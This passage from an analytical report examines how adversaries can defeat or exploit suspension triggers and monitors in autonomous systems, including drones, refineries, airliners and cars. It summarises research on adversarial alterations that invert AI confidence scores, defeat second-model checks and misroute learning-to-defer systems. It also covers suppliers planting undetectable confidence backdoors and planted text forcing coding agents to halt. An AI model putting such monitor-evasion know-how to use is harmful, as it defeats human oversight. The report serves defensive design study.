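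They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence scores unrelated to correctness would give 0.5. The median over seven ways of measuring confidence was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean pictures, and 0.09 or lower under attack, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence scores than right ones. That attacker knew which answers were right, but an attacker without this knowledge, tested on two of the seven measures, still lowered the figure to between 0.26 and 0.46.

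The researchers then simulated a system that defers when its confidence is low, with a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When they aimed the attack at this threshold check, the answers the system accepted were less accurate than if it had accepted everything, for all 12 combinations of model and question set.

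These attacks required full access to the model's internals and control over the digital picture. The attacker also had to compute each alteration separately, and alterations made for one model did not work on another. JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attack could move the score by a quarter to two-thirds. An enemy who paints a pattern on a roof has far less control over the picture, because the angle and light keep changing. But access to the internals may be easier to get than it sounds, because anyone can download an open-weight model and an enemy could recover a model from a crashed drone.

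Training the confidence measure to resist the attack made it less informative on clean pictures. In one case, light training gave a score of 0.865 on clean pictures and 0.061 under attack. The setting that did best under attack scored only 0.385 there, still worse than chance, and 0.629 on clean pictures. A trigger using that setting would work poorly on clean pictures and still fail under attack.

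Models designed to estimate their own uncertainty are also vulnerable. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small alterations to images nearly erased the difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Lowering the uncertainty of unfamiliar images proved harder than raising that of familiar ones. This favours the defender a little, because an attacker must lower uncertainty to keep a trigger from firing. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks could change the confidence a model states in words without changing its answer. Those attacks mostly tried to lower stated confidence, so they are better evidence about false triggers than about missed ones.

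The attacker may also be the supplier. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that whoever builds a model can set its confidence freely for a chosen group of inputs without changing its other outputs. The demonstration lowered confidence, but the proof implies that a supplier could also raise it, for instance on images of one type of vehicle. Accuracy tests would not reveal the change. A buyer would have to compare confidence scores with outcomes for that type of vehicle, but would not know which type to check.

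### Sending the decision to the wrong place

Some systems learn when to call a person instead of comparing a score with a threshold. A separate model assigns each case to the software or to one of several experts, depending on which is likely to handle it best. An attacker can change who receives the case without changing anyone's answers. The software may then keep a decision it should have handed over, or hand it to someone who can't judge it.

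Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), using pictures from 100 categories and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time in certain categories, and one had only a few such categories. The table gives the percentage of pictures the whole system classified correctly.

| System | No attack | Case sent to any wrong choice | Case sent to the weak expert |
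|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| Hardened | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 |

The hardened version, trained on the worst alterations within a set limit, loses 5.8 percentage points of accuracy when nobody attacks and gains 32.6 against the general attack. It is therefore more accurate overall if an attacker alters more than about 15% of cases. Overall accuracy can mislead, though, because an enemy might alter only one case in a hundred and choose the one that matters. On a test of finding objects in pictures, hardening lowered the accuracy score only from 44.4 to 43.9 without an attack and raised it from 9.7 to 39.0 under attack.

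Simulated experts answer every case they receive. A real officer might notice that a case is outside her field and pass it on, which would weaken the attack, or she might assume that the case was sent to her for a reason.

### Sensors that agree on the wrong answer

Comparing sensors exposes many false signals if the enemy can reach only one of them. But a satellite receiver calculates its position, speed, altitude and time from the same signals, so a well-made false signal can keep all four consistent, and a second receiver will give the same false readings.

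Motion sensors are more useful because they need no signal from outside. Their weakness is that their errors grow. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the estimated position after a time *t* is wrong by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the estimated position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A monitor that allows for this error must tolerate a 1.8-kilometre gap between the estimated position and the satellite position after ten minutes, so a false signal that departs slowly enough from the true one will stay within the limit. A drone that estimates its movement from airspeed and a compass has the same problem with wind, because a light crosswind could also explain a satellite position that drifts sideways at 1 metre a second.

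*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, describes the detection of satellite spoofing as relatively mature and treats attacks on cameras as the greater concern. It warns that a single error in perception can spread to planning and control, and that combining sensors can amplify it. In the drone, this would happen if the software used a false satellite position to "correct" accurate motion sensors. Mature methods may well catch a sudden jump in position, but a false position that shifts slowly enough can still pass for normal sensor drift.

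In the extreme case, Urbina and his co-authors point out, an attacker who controls every sensor and every motor or valve can report exactly the readings the monitor predicts while driving the machine into any state. The deviation is zero, so no threshold would detect the attack. For the drone, this would mean the enemy was already inside its computer.

### What defences can do

Independent sensors are probably the best defence, but sensors that fail independently in accidents may not do so under attack. Two monitors that rarely miss the same accident will both miss an attack by someone who can deceive each of them. The designer has to ask how much harder it is to deceive the second sensor after the first. A camera that matches the ground to a stored map is a good second sensor against an attacker who uses false radio signals, because those signals can't change what the camera sees, but it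 works badly at night or over the sea.

Using data from a large American water utility, Urbina and colleagues found that an attacker could do less without being detected when a monitor modelled two closely related signals together than when it modelled each separately. This held provided that the attacker controlled only one of the signals.

Checking one AI model with another gives less protection. Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked a second, separately trained model whether the first model's answer was right, and gave the attacker increasing access to the second model. The scores use the same scale as before, on which a check that scores 0.5 is useless.

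| Attacker's access to the second model | Average score |
|---|---:|
| No attack at all | 0.655 |
| None | 0.571 |
| Its decisions | 0.601 |
| Its numerical scores | 0.480 |
| Its internals | 0.287 |

The second model's judgments were mediocre even before the attack, but they stayed better than chance as long as the attacker could see no more than its yes-or-no decisions. On the same pictures, the first model's own confidence fell to about 0.05. Hiding a monitor's numerical scores therefore seems worthwhile, even though hiding its settings gives little protection.

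Authentication attaches a cryptographic check to each message that only someone with the right key can produce. The device that altered readings at the test plant worked because the plant's network had no such check. Authentication would not have stopped somebody from tampering with the water around the sensor, since the sensor would then have sent a correctly signed false reading. Satellite receivers have a further weakness because they calculate their position from signal arrival times. An attacker can shift the calculated position by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, without forging anything.

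A sensor may also be identifiable by the random noise in its readings. CPS-VO, an online network for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a study that identified sensors this way with an accuracy above 90%. At a water-treatment plant, the method detected attacks that researchers had designed to evade statistical monitors. A more capable attacker might learn to imitate the noise. Also, if one identification in ten or twenty is wrong, the monitor needs several identifications before it can safely suspend a function.

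Active probing tests whether a signal responds to something the attacker could not predict. The drone might make small sideways movements at random moments and check that its satellite position follows. If each movement is 2 metres and the readings also scatter by 2 metres, one movement is too few to tell, but averaging over 16 reduces the scatter to half a metre, enough to reveal a missing response. This would expose a recording or an invented track, but not a slow shift added to the true position, because the shifted position still follows every movement. Probing also uses energy and degrades the drone's images, and an enemy who tracks the drone by radar could copy the movements.

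None of these defences fully prevents an attacker from introducing errors that stay below the threshold, so designers should limit what an attacker can achieve with them. In the earlier example, the hidden position error is at most 2 × (7.35 + 0.5*n*) metres after *n* seconds. If target coordinates must be accurate to within 50 metres, the drone should lose its permission to nominate targets unless an independent source has confirmed its position in the last 35 seconds. If the drone must stay out of a neighbouring country and may fly for ten minutes without confirmation, its boundary should lie at least 615 metres inside the real border.

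Such limits work even if the monitor never detects the attack. However, they work only when the hidden error grows at a known rate. A vision model's errors don't grow this way, because one altered picture can put a school bus on the target list at once. An enemy can also use the limits to take away the drone's permission to nominate targets, just by preventing it from confirming its position for 35 seconds.

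## Can an adversary use a trigger to disable or steer the system?

Forcing a trigger to fire is usually easier than preventing it from firing. An enemy can make the imaginary reconnaissance drone's monitor fire by drowning out the real satellite signals, which takes little power, but hiding a false position from the monitor requires sending signals that look right. Hunt's 2026 CNN article *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports that satellite signals are about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and weaken over more than 20,000 kilometres.

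Better detection won't stop an enemy on the ground from switching off the function by jamming the drone. Jamming makes the drone's position data unreliable, so the trigger is genuine and would still occur if a designer eliminated every false one.

An enemy who knows the trigger can use it to stop the machine or, if the fallback is predictable, to choose what the machine does next. The enemy can also cause repeated alarms that wear operators down until they loosen the rule. The machine then fails to suspend when it should, even if the enemy could not deceive the monitor directly.

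### Two shutdowns at a refinery

Many industrial plants have safety controllers that shut down the process when conditions become dangerous. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the process. E&E News compares the Triconex controllers at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery, to a household circuit breaker, because they act without waiting for a person's approval. In 2017, intruders put malware called Triton into these controllers.

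Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) describes what followed. On 2 June the malware accidentally shut down one controller, and the refinery stopped. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. On 4 August six controllers started a safety shutdown that stopped the refinery for ten days. The laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks low for a shutdown of that length.

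The intruders probably wanted neither shutdown. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that they designed Triton to keep the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. If the allegation is right, they wanted the system to miss a trigger and fail to stop the plant when it should. A fault during the intrusion set off the two shutdowns. Triton is therefore good evidence that someone with access to the safety controllers could force a shutdown, but weak evidence that adversaries try to.

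The August shutdown also shows that a forced stop can help the defenders. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the controllers stopped because the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. The check did not identify the malware, but it halted a plant whose safety system had become unreliable, and it led to the investigation that exposed the intrusion. If the engineers had relaxed the check after it stopped the refinery for no apparent reason in June, they might have given the intruders what they wanted.

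The diagnosis in June was wrong. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist quoted in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, calls the June investigation "insufficient". The intruders kept their access for two more months and ran their programs several times. A shutdown caused by an adversary can look exactly like a breakdown, and people who have seen many breakdowns will tend to assume it is another one.

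The coding agents Claude Code and Codex both halt after three denied actions in a row, so an outsider could perhaps force a halt by planting text that leads the agent to propose forbidden actions. The user would lose some time, but that is much better than the agent carrying out the planted instructions.

### Steering through the fallback

If a defender jams a drone carrying explosives over an airport and it hovers or lands, the explosives are still at the airport. In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to move such a drone somewhere safer. They examined how four consumer models on autopilot respond to doubtful satellite positions, and whether a defender could use those responses to steer them.

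The researchers flew three of the models ten times each, with government permission, and tested the fourth in simulation from 15 false starting positions. The table's last column gives the largest angle between the direction they intended and the direction the drone flew.

| Model | When the satellite signal fails | When a signal returns | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---:|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers without satellites | Hovers using satellites | About 19° |
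| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers without satellites | Hovers using satellites | Under 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its route | About 10° |
| 3DR Solo (simulated) | Hovers without satellites | Stays in the fallback until a pilot intervenes | Under 9° |

After flying 100 metres, a drone with a 19-degree error in direction is about 33 metres to one side of the intended line. With a 3-degree error, it is about 5 metres off. Eight of the ten Phantom 3 flights stayed within 10 degrees of the intended direction. An operator who can see the drone could also correct its direction.

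The two DJI models and the Bebop went back to satellite positioning when they received a usable signal, even a false one. This helps between tall buildings, where the real signal drops out and returns, but Noh and colleagues point out that the designers did not consider spoofing. A drone that holds its place or follows a route corrects for any drift it measures, so an attacker who supplies a false position can influence the correction. The Phantom 4 also used a second satellite system, which made it harder to redirect but did not protect it.

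The Solo, by contrast, did not return to satellite positioning by itself, so a false signal had no further effect once its fallback had started. The researchers could steer it only by keeping the trigger from firing, which is harder. They managed this in simulation because the Solo's software starts the fallback only after about a second of disagreement between the satellite receiver and the motion sensors.

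A trigger that fired at the first disagreement would block this attack. Noh and colleagues doubt that many drones could use one, because signals bouncing off buildings cause frequent false alarms, and the drone would keep abandoning its mission. They are writing about terrorists' drones, but a delivery company has the same problem. A trigger that is practical in a city has to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

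These were small tests of old drone models. The researchers assumed that the defender could track the drone, knew its model, had already jammed its remote control and, for the Bebop, knew where it was heading. The angles are therefore weak evidence about military drones with encrypted satellite signals and better motion sensors. The comparison between fallbacks is more likely to apply to them, since it depends on a simple design choice. If a machine resumes a function based on evidence that an attacker controls, the attacker can exploit both the failure and the recovery.

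An adversary can also exploit a fixed limit. Noh and colleagues cite a 2015 demonstration in which Lin Huang and Qing Yang made a DJI drone land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone. The no-fly rule worked as intended, but the drone landed where Huang and Yang wanted it to. If the imaginary reconnaissance drone returns home when its radio fails but lands when it appears to have crossed a border, an enemy who can cause either condition can choose whether it returns or lands.

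### Alarms that crews learn to ignore

Airliners provide recent evidence of how repeated alarms affect people. Their terrain warning is a safety monitor that outsiders on the ground can set off, and crews have to decide each time whether to believe it. It is not strictly a suspension trigger, because it prompts the pilots to climb and leaves the flying to them.

GPS spoofing comes mostly from armed forces trying to confuse drones and missiles, but the false signals also reach passing airliners. If there is a mountain ahead of the false position, the aircraft's terrain warning system issues a pull-up warning even though the aircraft is at a safe altitude. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which drew on 950 participants from across the industry, calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and warns of an "increasing normalization of risk". It counted about 1,500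 spoofed flights a day, compared with 300 a day in the first half of 2024. The warning system may also keep malfunctioning after the real signal returns.

Interference with satellite navigation remains a problem. Hunt cites an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day, although this count and the earlier one may not measure the same thing. In July 2026, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a page from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), still listed "terrain warning anomalies" among the effects. One false signal can also disturb several systems. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation*, from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), also lists effects on runway-overrun alerts and collision avoidance.

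A false warning can be expensive. RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* (2025) describes an airliner that spent a week on the ground after a false warning that the foundation attributes to interference. A missed warning is more dangerous. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025) warns that a false position can suppress a necessary terrain warning as well as cause an unnecessary one, so a crew may get false warnings over the sea and none near high ground.

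Some crews have responded by turning the alarm off. An anonymous commercial pilot told CNN's Hunt that pilots sometimes have to silence the terrain warnings. OPSGROUP recommends that crews disable only the look-ahead function, to prevent false alerts at cruise altitude, and only if their airline has approved the procedure. This removes almost no protection at 11,000 metres, which is higher than any mountain. It becomes dangerous if the crew forgets to switch the function back on before descending, or switches it on but no longer trusts its warnings.

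The US Federal Aviation Administration shares the second concern, warning in a 2026 guide that Hunt quotes that trust in these systems "can be difficult to regain" and that its loss may affect how crews respond to alerts. Neither this warning nor the workgroup's report measures how much more slowly crews now react. The workgroup found no targeted attack on a civilian aircraft, so nobody seems to have set out to erode these pilots' trust. An enemy who did could choose how many alarms sounded and when.

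### When is it worth stopping?

Ignoring an alarm can be a sensible decision. Let *p* be the chance that harm follows if the machine carries on, *H* the size of that harm and *C* the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents the harm completely, it pays when

$$pH>C$$

Suppose that ignoring a correct alarm does 100 units of harm and stopping the function does 10. Stopping then breaks even when the alarm has a 10% chance of being right. If a drone's monitor raises one alarm an hour and is right half the time, the expected harm from ignoring an alarm is 50, so the operators should stop the function whenever the alarm sounds.

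Now an enemy adds nine false alarms an hour. The number of genuine alarms is unchanged, but they make up only 5% of the total, so the expected harm from ignoring one alarm falls to 5. Over an hour, the two policies compare as follows.

| | One alarm an hour | Ten alarms an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 50% | 5% |
| Harm if operators ignore every alarm | 50 | 50 |
| Cost if they stop at every alarm | 10 | 100 |

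An adversary needs to cause only four extra false alarms an hour, not nine, to bring the chance that an alarm is real down to 10%. Any more than four make stopping worse than continuing.

On these figures the operators ought to ignore the alarms, which may be what the enemy wants. The 5% describes the past hour, when the enemy was sending mostly false alarms. Once the operators have loosened the rule, the enemy can switch to real attacks. Three real attacks an hour would raise the harm from 50 to 300, and an operator relying on last hour's figures would be slow to notice. A sudden burst of false alarms is some evidence that an enemy is nearby and wants the monitor disabled or ignored.

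A better way to loosen the rule is to have the operators stop only when a second sensor confirms the alarm. Suppose that the enemy can't influence this sensor, and that it confirms 80% of genuine alarms and 10% of false ones. Out of ten alarms an hour, it confirms an average of 0.4 genuine ones and 0.95 false ones. The stops do harm of 13.5 and the missed alarms do harm of 10, for a total of 23.5, compared with 50 for ignoring every alarm and 100 for stopping every time. The advantage disappears if the enemy can set off the second sensor too.

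Designers can also reduce the harm done by stopping. If the drone only loses its permission to nominate targets, and only for a minute, the harm might be 2 instead of 10. The break-even chance is then 2%, and the enemy needs 24 extra false alarms an hour to reach it. This also supports the graded responses that Dai and his co-authors propose, in which the first alarm only narrows what the machine may do.

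The figure of 10 for the harm of stopping is an average, but an enemy will force the stop when it does the most harm. If a patrol under fire depends on the drone to see who is shooting, the harm of losing it might be 60. The break-even chance is then 60%, so the operators should ignore even an alarm that is right half the time. Designers can allow for this by setting different rules for different phases of a mission, much as the F-16's collision-avoidance system blocks automatic pull-ups during landing.

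An accident in December 2024 shows how much timing can matter. An Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny lost its satellite positioning and received "pull up" warnings in fog. After two failed attempts to land, the crew turned back. The aircraft lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president later attributed the crash to Russian missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone. Hunt quotes Benoit Figuet, who tracks satellite interference, as saying that the interference was not the primary cause of the crash but had prevented the landing. Abandoning an approach in fog is usually the safe choice, but this aircraft was in airspace where missiles were flying.

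### Does jamming create a protected zone?

If jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can jam continuously and put whatever it wants to protect near the jammer. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, considers this objection in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving the weapon with full permissions would not repair the damage but would let it attack on worse evidence.

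He would take away only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. A jammed weapon might lose its permission to attack but still navigate, observe, follow a target, relay data or move to another area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but it would need fresh outside confirmation to attack other kinds.

A hypothetical armed version of the reconnaissance drone illustrates how much this saves. The enemy jams its radio and satellite receiver but not its cameras.

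| Permission | Evidence it depends on | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Motion sensors, and a camera that matches the ground to a map | Kept by day over land |
| Follow a vehicle | Camera | Kept |
| Nominate targets | Accurate position and a link to the officer | Lost |
| Finish an attack on a tank the officer has chosen | Unbroken camera track | Kept for a few seconds |
| Attack a van in a town | Fresh confirmation from the officer | Lost |

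The reply works well for the first two rows. The drone remains useful and can report what it saw in the jammed area once it leaves. An enemy can hide much less from it than from a drone that returns home at the first sign of interference.

But the last row still describes a protected zone. If the enemy runs its headquarters from a van in the town, jamming prevents this drone from attacking it. The enemy can also protect the tank by adding smoke, which would interrupt the camera track. Oktenli's rule makes the zone smaller and harder to create, because the enemy must defeat each kind of evidence separately, but it doesn't eliminate the zone.

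This matters less if the army can attack the van without the jammed link, for example with artillery, crewed aircraft or a drone on a fibre-optic cable. A continuous jammer also reveals its own location, which makes it a target. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference takes fewer resources and is harder to find, which is one reason he wants strict conditions for restoring permissions.

How much the enemy gains by jamming also depends on how often the weapon would be wrong if it attacked anyway. On the earlier figures, holding fire is better when more than one attack in ten would hit the wrong target. If jamming raises the error rate from 2% to 5%, holding fire in the protected zone does more harm than good. If the rate rises to 30%, the enemy has gained much less than it seems, because many of the attacks it prevented would have killed the wrong people. Oktenli's principle is a sensible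 way to assign permissions, but he gives no error rates and reports no trial, so it does not settle whether an army can do without the engagements it gives up.

The comparison also leaves out the legal duty to presume that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. That duty has no exception for doubt that the enemy created, so a commander may have to give up some attacks even when the comparison favours them.

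### Which fallback gives an enemy the least?

When a machine loses its communications link, some of the usual fallbacks give an enemy more to gain by forcing them than others do. The fallback that is safest when the link is lost by accident may be a poor choice in war.

| Fallback | What the enemy gains by forcing it | How to reduce the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Little from the trigger, but the drone may act on false data | Suspend the permissions that use the data |
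| Hold | A drone that stays in one area and uses up its battery | Limit the time and vary the path |
| Return | A route that leads to the crew | Choose a return point away from the crew |
| Land | Possibly an intact drone with its software | Land only in areas the army controls |
| Deactivate | A destroyed drone for the price of a radio signal | Reserve it for cases where flying on is more dangerous |

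Landing may lead to the loss of more than one drone, because an enemy who recovers the vision model can use it to prepare altered images that fool the other drones. Deactivation usually leaves less to recover, but it lets an enemy destroy a drone with a jammer instead of an air-defence missile.

If any of these fallbacks relies on satellite positions, the enemy may be able to choose where it happens as well as when. Noh and colleagues used false satellite positions to move Phantom drones even though the drones were hovering as designed. If a drone instead hovers using a camera or motion sensors, the enemy can still make it stop but can't steer it with a false satellite position. However, the drone will drift and may need a person to restart its mission.

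Suppose that a crew has to choose between returning and holding. When the link fails by accident, returning costs 2, and holding costs 5 because it uses up the battery. When an enemy forces the trigger, returning costs 30 because it may reveal the crew's position, and holding costs 15. If *a* is the share of triggers that the enemy forces, returning has the lower expected cost when

$$2(1-a)+30a<5(1-a)+15a$$

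This holds as long as the enemy forces fewer than one in six triggers. Nobody forces triggers in peacetime tests, so returning will look like the obvious choice. Once the enemy learns that it can follow a returning drone to its crew, the enemy has a reason to force the trigger more often, and the share that made returning look safe no longer applies.

Changing the fallback can help more than choosing between returning and holding. If the drone returns to a field several kilometres from the crew, the loss from a forced return might be 10 instead of 30. Returning is then better than holding, no matter what share of the triggers the enemy forces, although somebody has to walk to the field and collect the drone.

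## What happens to the person who receives authority?

Even when a trigger fires at the right moment, over a working link and with no enemy involved, the handback can still fail if the person receiving authority is unavailable, uninformed or out of practice, or has too little time. Suppose the imaginary reconnaissance drone meets snow and passes the decision about a vehicle to an officer. She has to be at her desk and not busy with another drone. She needs a usable picture and has to know what failed. She must have chosen targets by hand recently enough to do it well, and she must be able to finish before the vehicle drives out of view.

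Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. An expert with ten minutes to decide still can't judge the situation if the screen is blank. If each of the four conditions holds in 95% of handbacks, independently of the others, all four hold in only about 81%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the operator must have the authority to intervene, which an officer who can only report the problem to a superior lacks.

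A person can also take a decision in name only. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. An officer who has three seconds to respond to a coloured box on a screen is probably doing the same.

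### Less practice for rarer failures

Availability depends mostly on staffing. The other three conditions tend to get worse the longer the automation works well. Someone who has had nothing to correct for weeks looks at the display less, and so knows less about what the system was doing when it stopped. Their skills fade without use. They also need more time, because they have to work out what is happening before they can act. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and pointed out that automation leaves operators with the abnormal cases, which take more skill than the routine work it removes.

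Suppose that a car returns control to its driver once in 1,000 hours and that drivers mishandle 1% of these handbacks, or ten in a million hours. If the car becomes ten times as reliable, it hands back control only once in 10,000 hours. Someone who drives 300 hours a year then gets a handback about once in 33 years instead of once in three. If lack of practice raises the share that drivers mishandle to 5%, they will mishandle five handbacks in a million hours. The more reliable car is still safer, but a designer who tested it with practised drivers would have predicted only one mishandled handback in that time.

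### Air France 447

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how quickly returning control to people can go wrong. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-accident investigation authority, BEA, describes how the aircraft's airspeed probes iced up over the Atlantic.

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, at about 35,000 feet, the airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalls, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

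The co-pilot who was flying said at once that he had the controls. He raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the limits within which it could fly. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

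The trigger worked. The software detected the inconsistent airspeed readings almost immediately, stopped the functions that depended on airspeed and alerted the crew. The readings were unreliable, and an autopilot that kept using them could have endangered the aircraft. But the handback met only one of the four conditions in full.

| Condition | On flight 447 |
|---|---|
| Available | Two pilots in their seats, one of whom took control immediately |
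| Informed | No message that the airspeed readings were the cause |
| Practised | No training in manual flying at high altitude |
| Enough time | Less than a minute, because the climb used up the margin |

The flight computers had a check for detecting several blocked probes, and it had triggered. But the crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control mode. The screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led them to think the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

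The stall warning later became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

The co-pilots had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, but these totals are a poor guide to the skill they needed. A few months earlier, both had practised losing airspeed readings in a simulator, but without the stream of error messages that appeared on the night of the accident. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, expecting the warning. Other crews might have done no better in some respects. The BEA examined earlier losses of airspeed readings in cruise and found that crews tended not to apply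 the emergency manoeuvre, and that nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant.

Time is the least obvious of the four. The captain's display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds and the co-pilot's for at most 61. Even in its reduced mode, the aircraft would have stayed practically level with only small corrections to stop it rolling, so the pilots needed to do very little for about a minute. The BEA attributes the violence of their first inputs largely to surprise, together with the lack of training at high altitude. A message such as "airspeed unreliable, hold pitch and thrust" might have helped more than a longer list of faults, though the startled pilots might not have followed it.

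### How long does a driver need?

Researchers have studied handbacks with thousands of drivers, mostly in simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the driver reads or watches a video. When the car reaches a limit of its automation, it sounds a takeover request, and the researchers measure how long the driver takes to steer or brake.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles on the transfer of control between vehicles and drivers. The largest synthesis among them, by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, covered 520 takeover cases, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers took 2.58 seconds to take over on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a busy one. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds in either case.

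An average is a poor guide to how much warning to give, because a few people are very slow. Young drivers on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a bell curve, about 1 driver in 280 would need more than seven seconds, the warning time researchers use most often. But real times have a longer tail on the slow side, and under a lognormal curve, which has the same average and spread but includes that tail, about 1 in 60 would need more than seven seconds.

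Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that the review cites, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds to respond when they had three seconds, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Designers therefore can't assume that people will react as quickly to a longer warning as they do in an emergency.

A driver can react quickly without understanding what is happening on the road. Reaction time is usually measured up to the moment the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moves the brake pedal by more than 10%, and a startled person can do either. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better awareness of the situation looked at the road and switched the automation off sooner. But measuring awareness did little to improve predictions of when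 drivers made their first deliberate steering or braking input.

Liang and colleagues subtracted drivers' reaction times from the warning times that various studies recommend. This left six seconds on average, more than twice the average reaction time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the recommended warning time is therefore for what the driver does after first touching the controls. The six seconds are only a rough guide, because some studies judged success by crashes and others by comfort.

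### After the driver takes over

The best recent evidence on those later seconds comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which draws on 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars steered and controlled their own speed, but drivers had to watch the road throughout, so they started most takeovers themselves rather than in response to a request. The researchers excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, and analysed the remaining 6,206 takeovers.

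The researchers measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The researchers estimated that about a quarter of the 2,031 cases were still unresolved after five seconds.

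These figures don't show that the drivers braked badly, or that the automation would have done better. People take over because a situation is getting worse, and it goes on getting worse until the brakes have had some effect. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s}{c}\right)=-1+\frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

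A car 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second will hit it in four seconds if the closing speed stays the same. When the driver brakes, this time to collision keeps falling until the deceleration *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. At the start, that threshold is 2.5 metres per second squared. Constant braking at 1.25 is just enough to avoid a collision, so a driver who brakes at 2 will stop closing with 15 metres to spare, even though the time to collision falls at first.

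Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers that looked dangerous, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of these 323 cases, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over. In about 30%, the recorded data about the vehicle ahead didn't match the video, for instance because the vehicle was missing from the data. If the system hasn't detected a vehicle, it can't request a takeover to avoid it, so a takeover depends on the driver noticing the vehicle.

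### If the driver doesn't respond

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, sets out what must happen when a driver doesn't respond to the car's request to take over. It covers cars that keep to their lane on a motorway without the driver watching. At first it applied only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, but an amendment raised the limit to 130.

The car has to check throughout that the driver is available, which means in the seat, belted and showing signs of being awake, such as blinking or moving the head. When it can't continue, it issues a takeover request, strengthens it within four seconds and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver hasn't taken over after at least ten seconds, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. In a severe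 failure it may start this manoeuvre without waiting.

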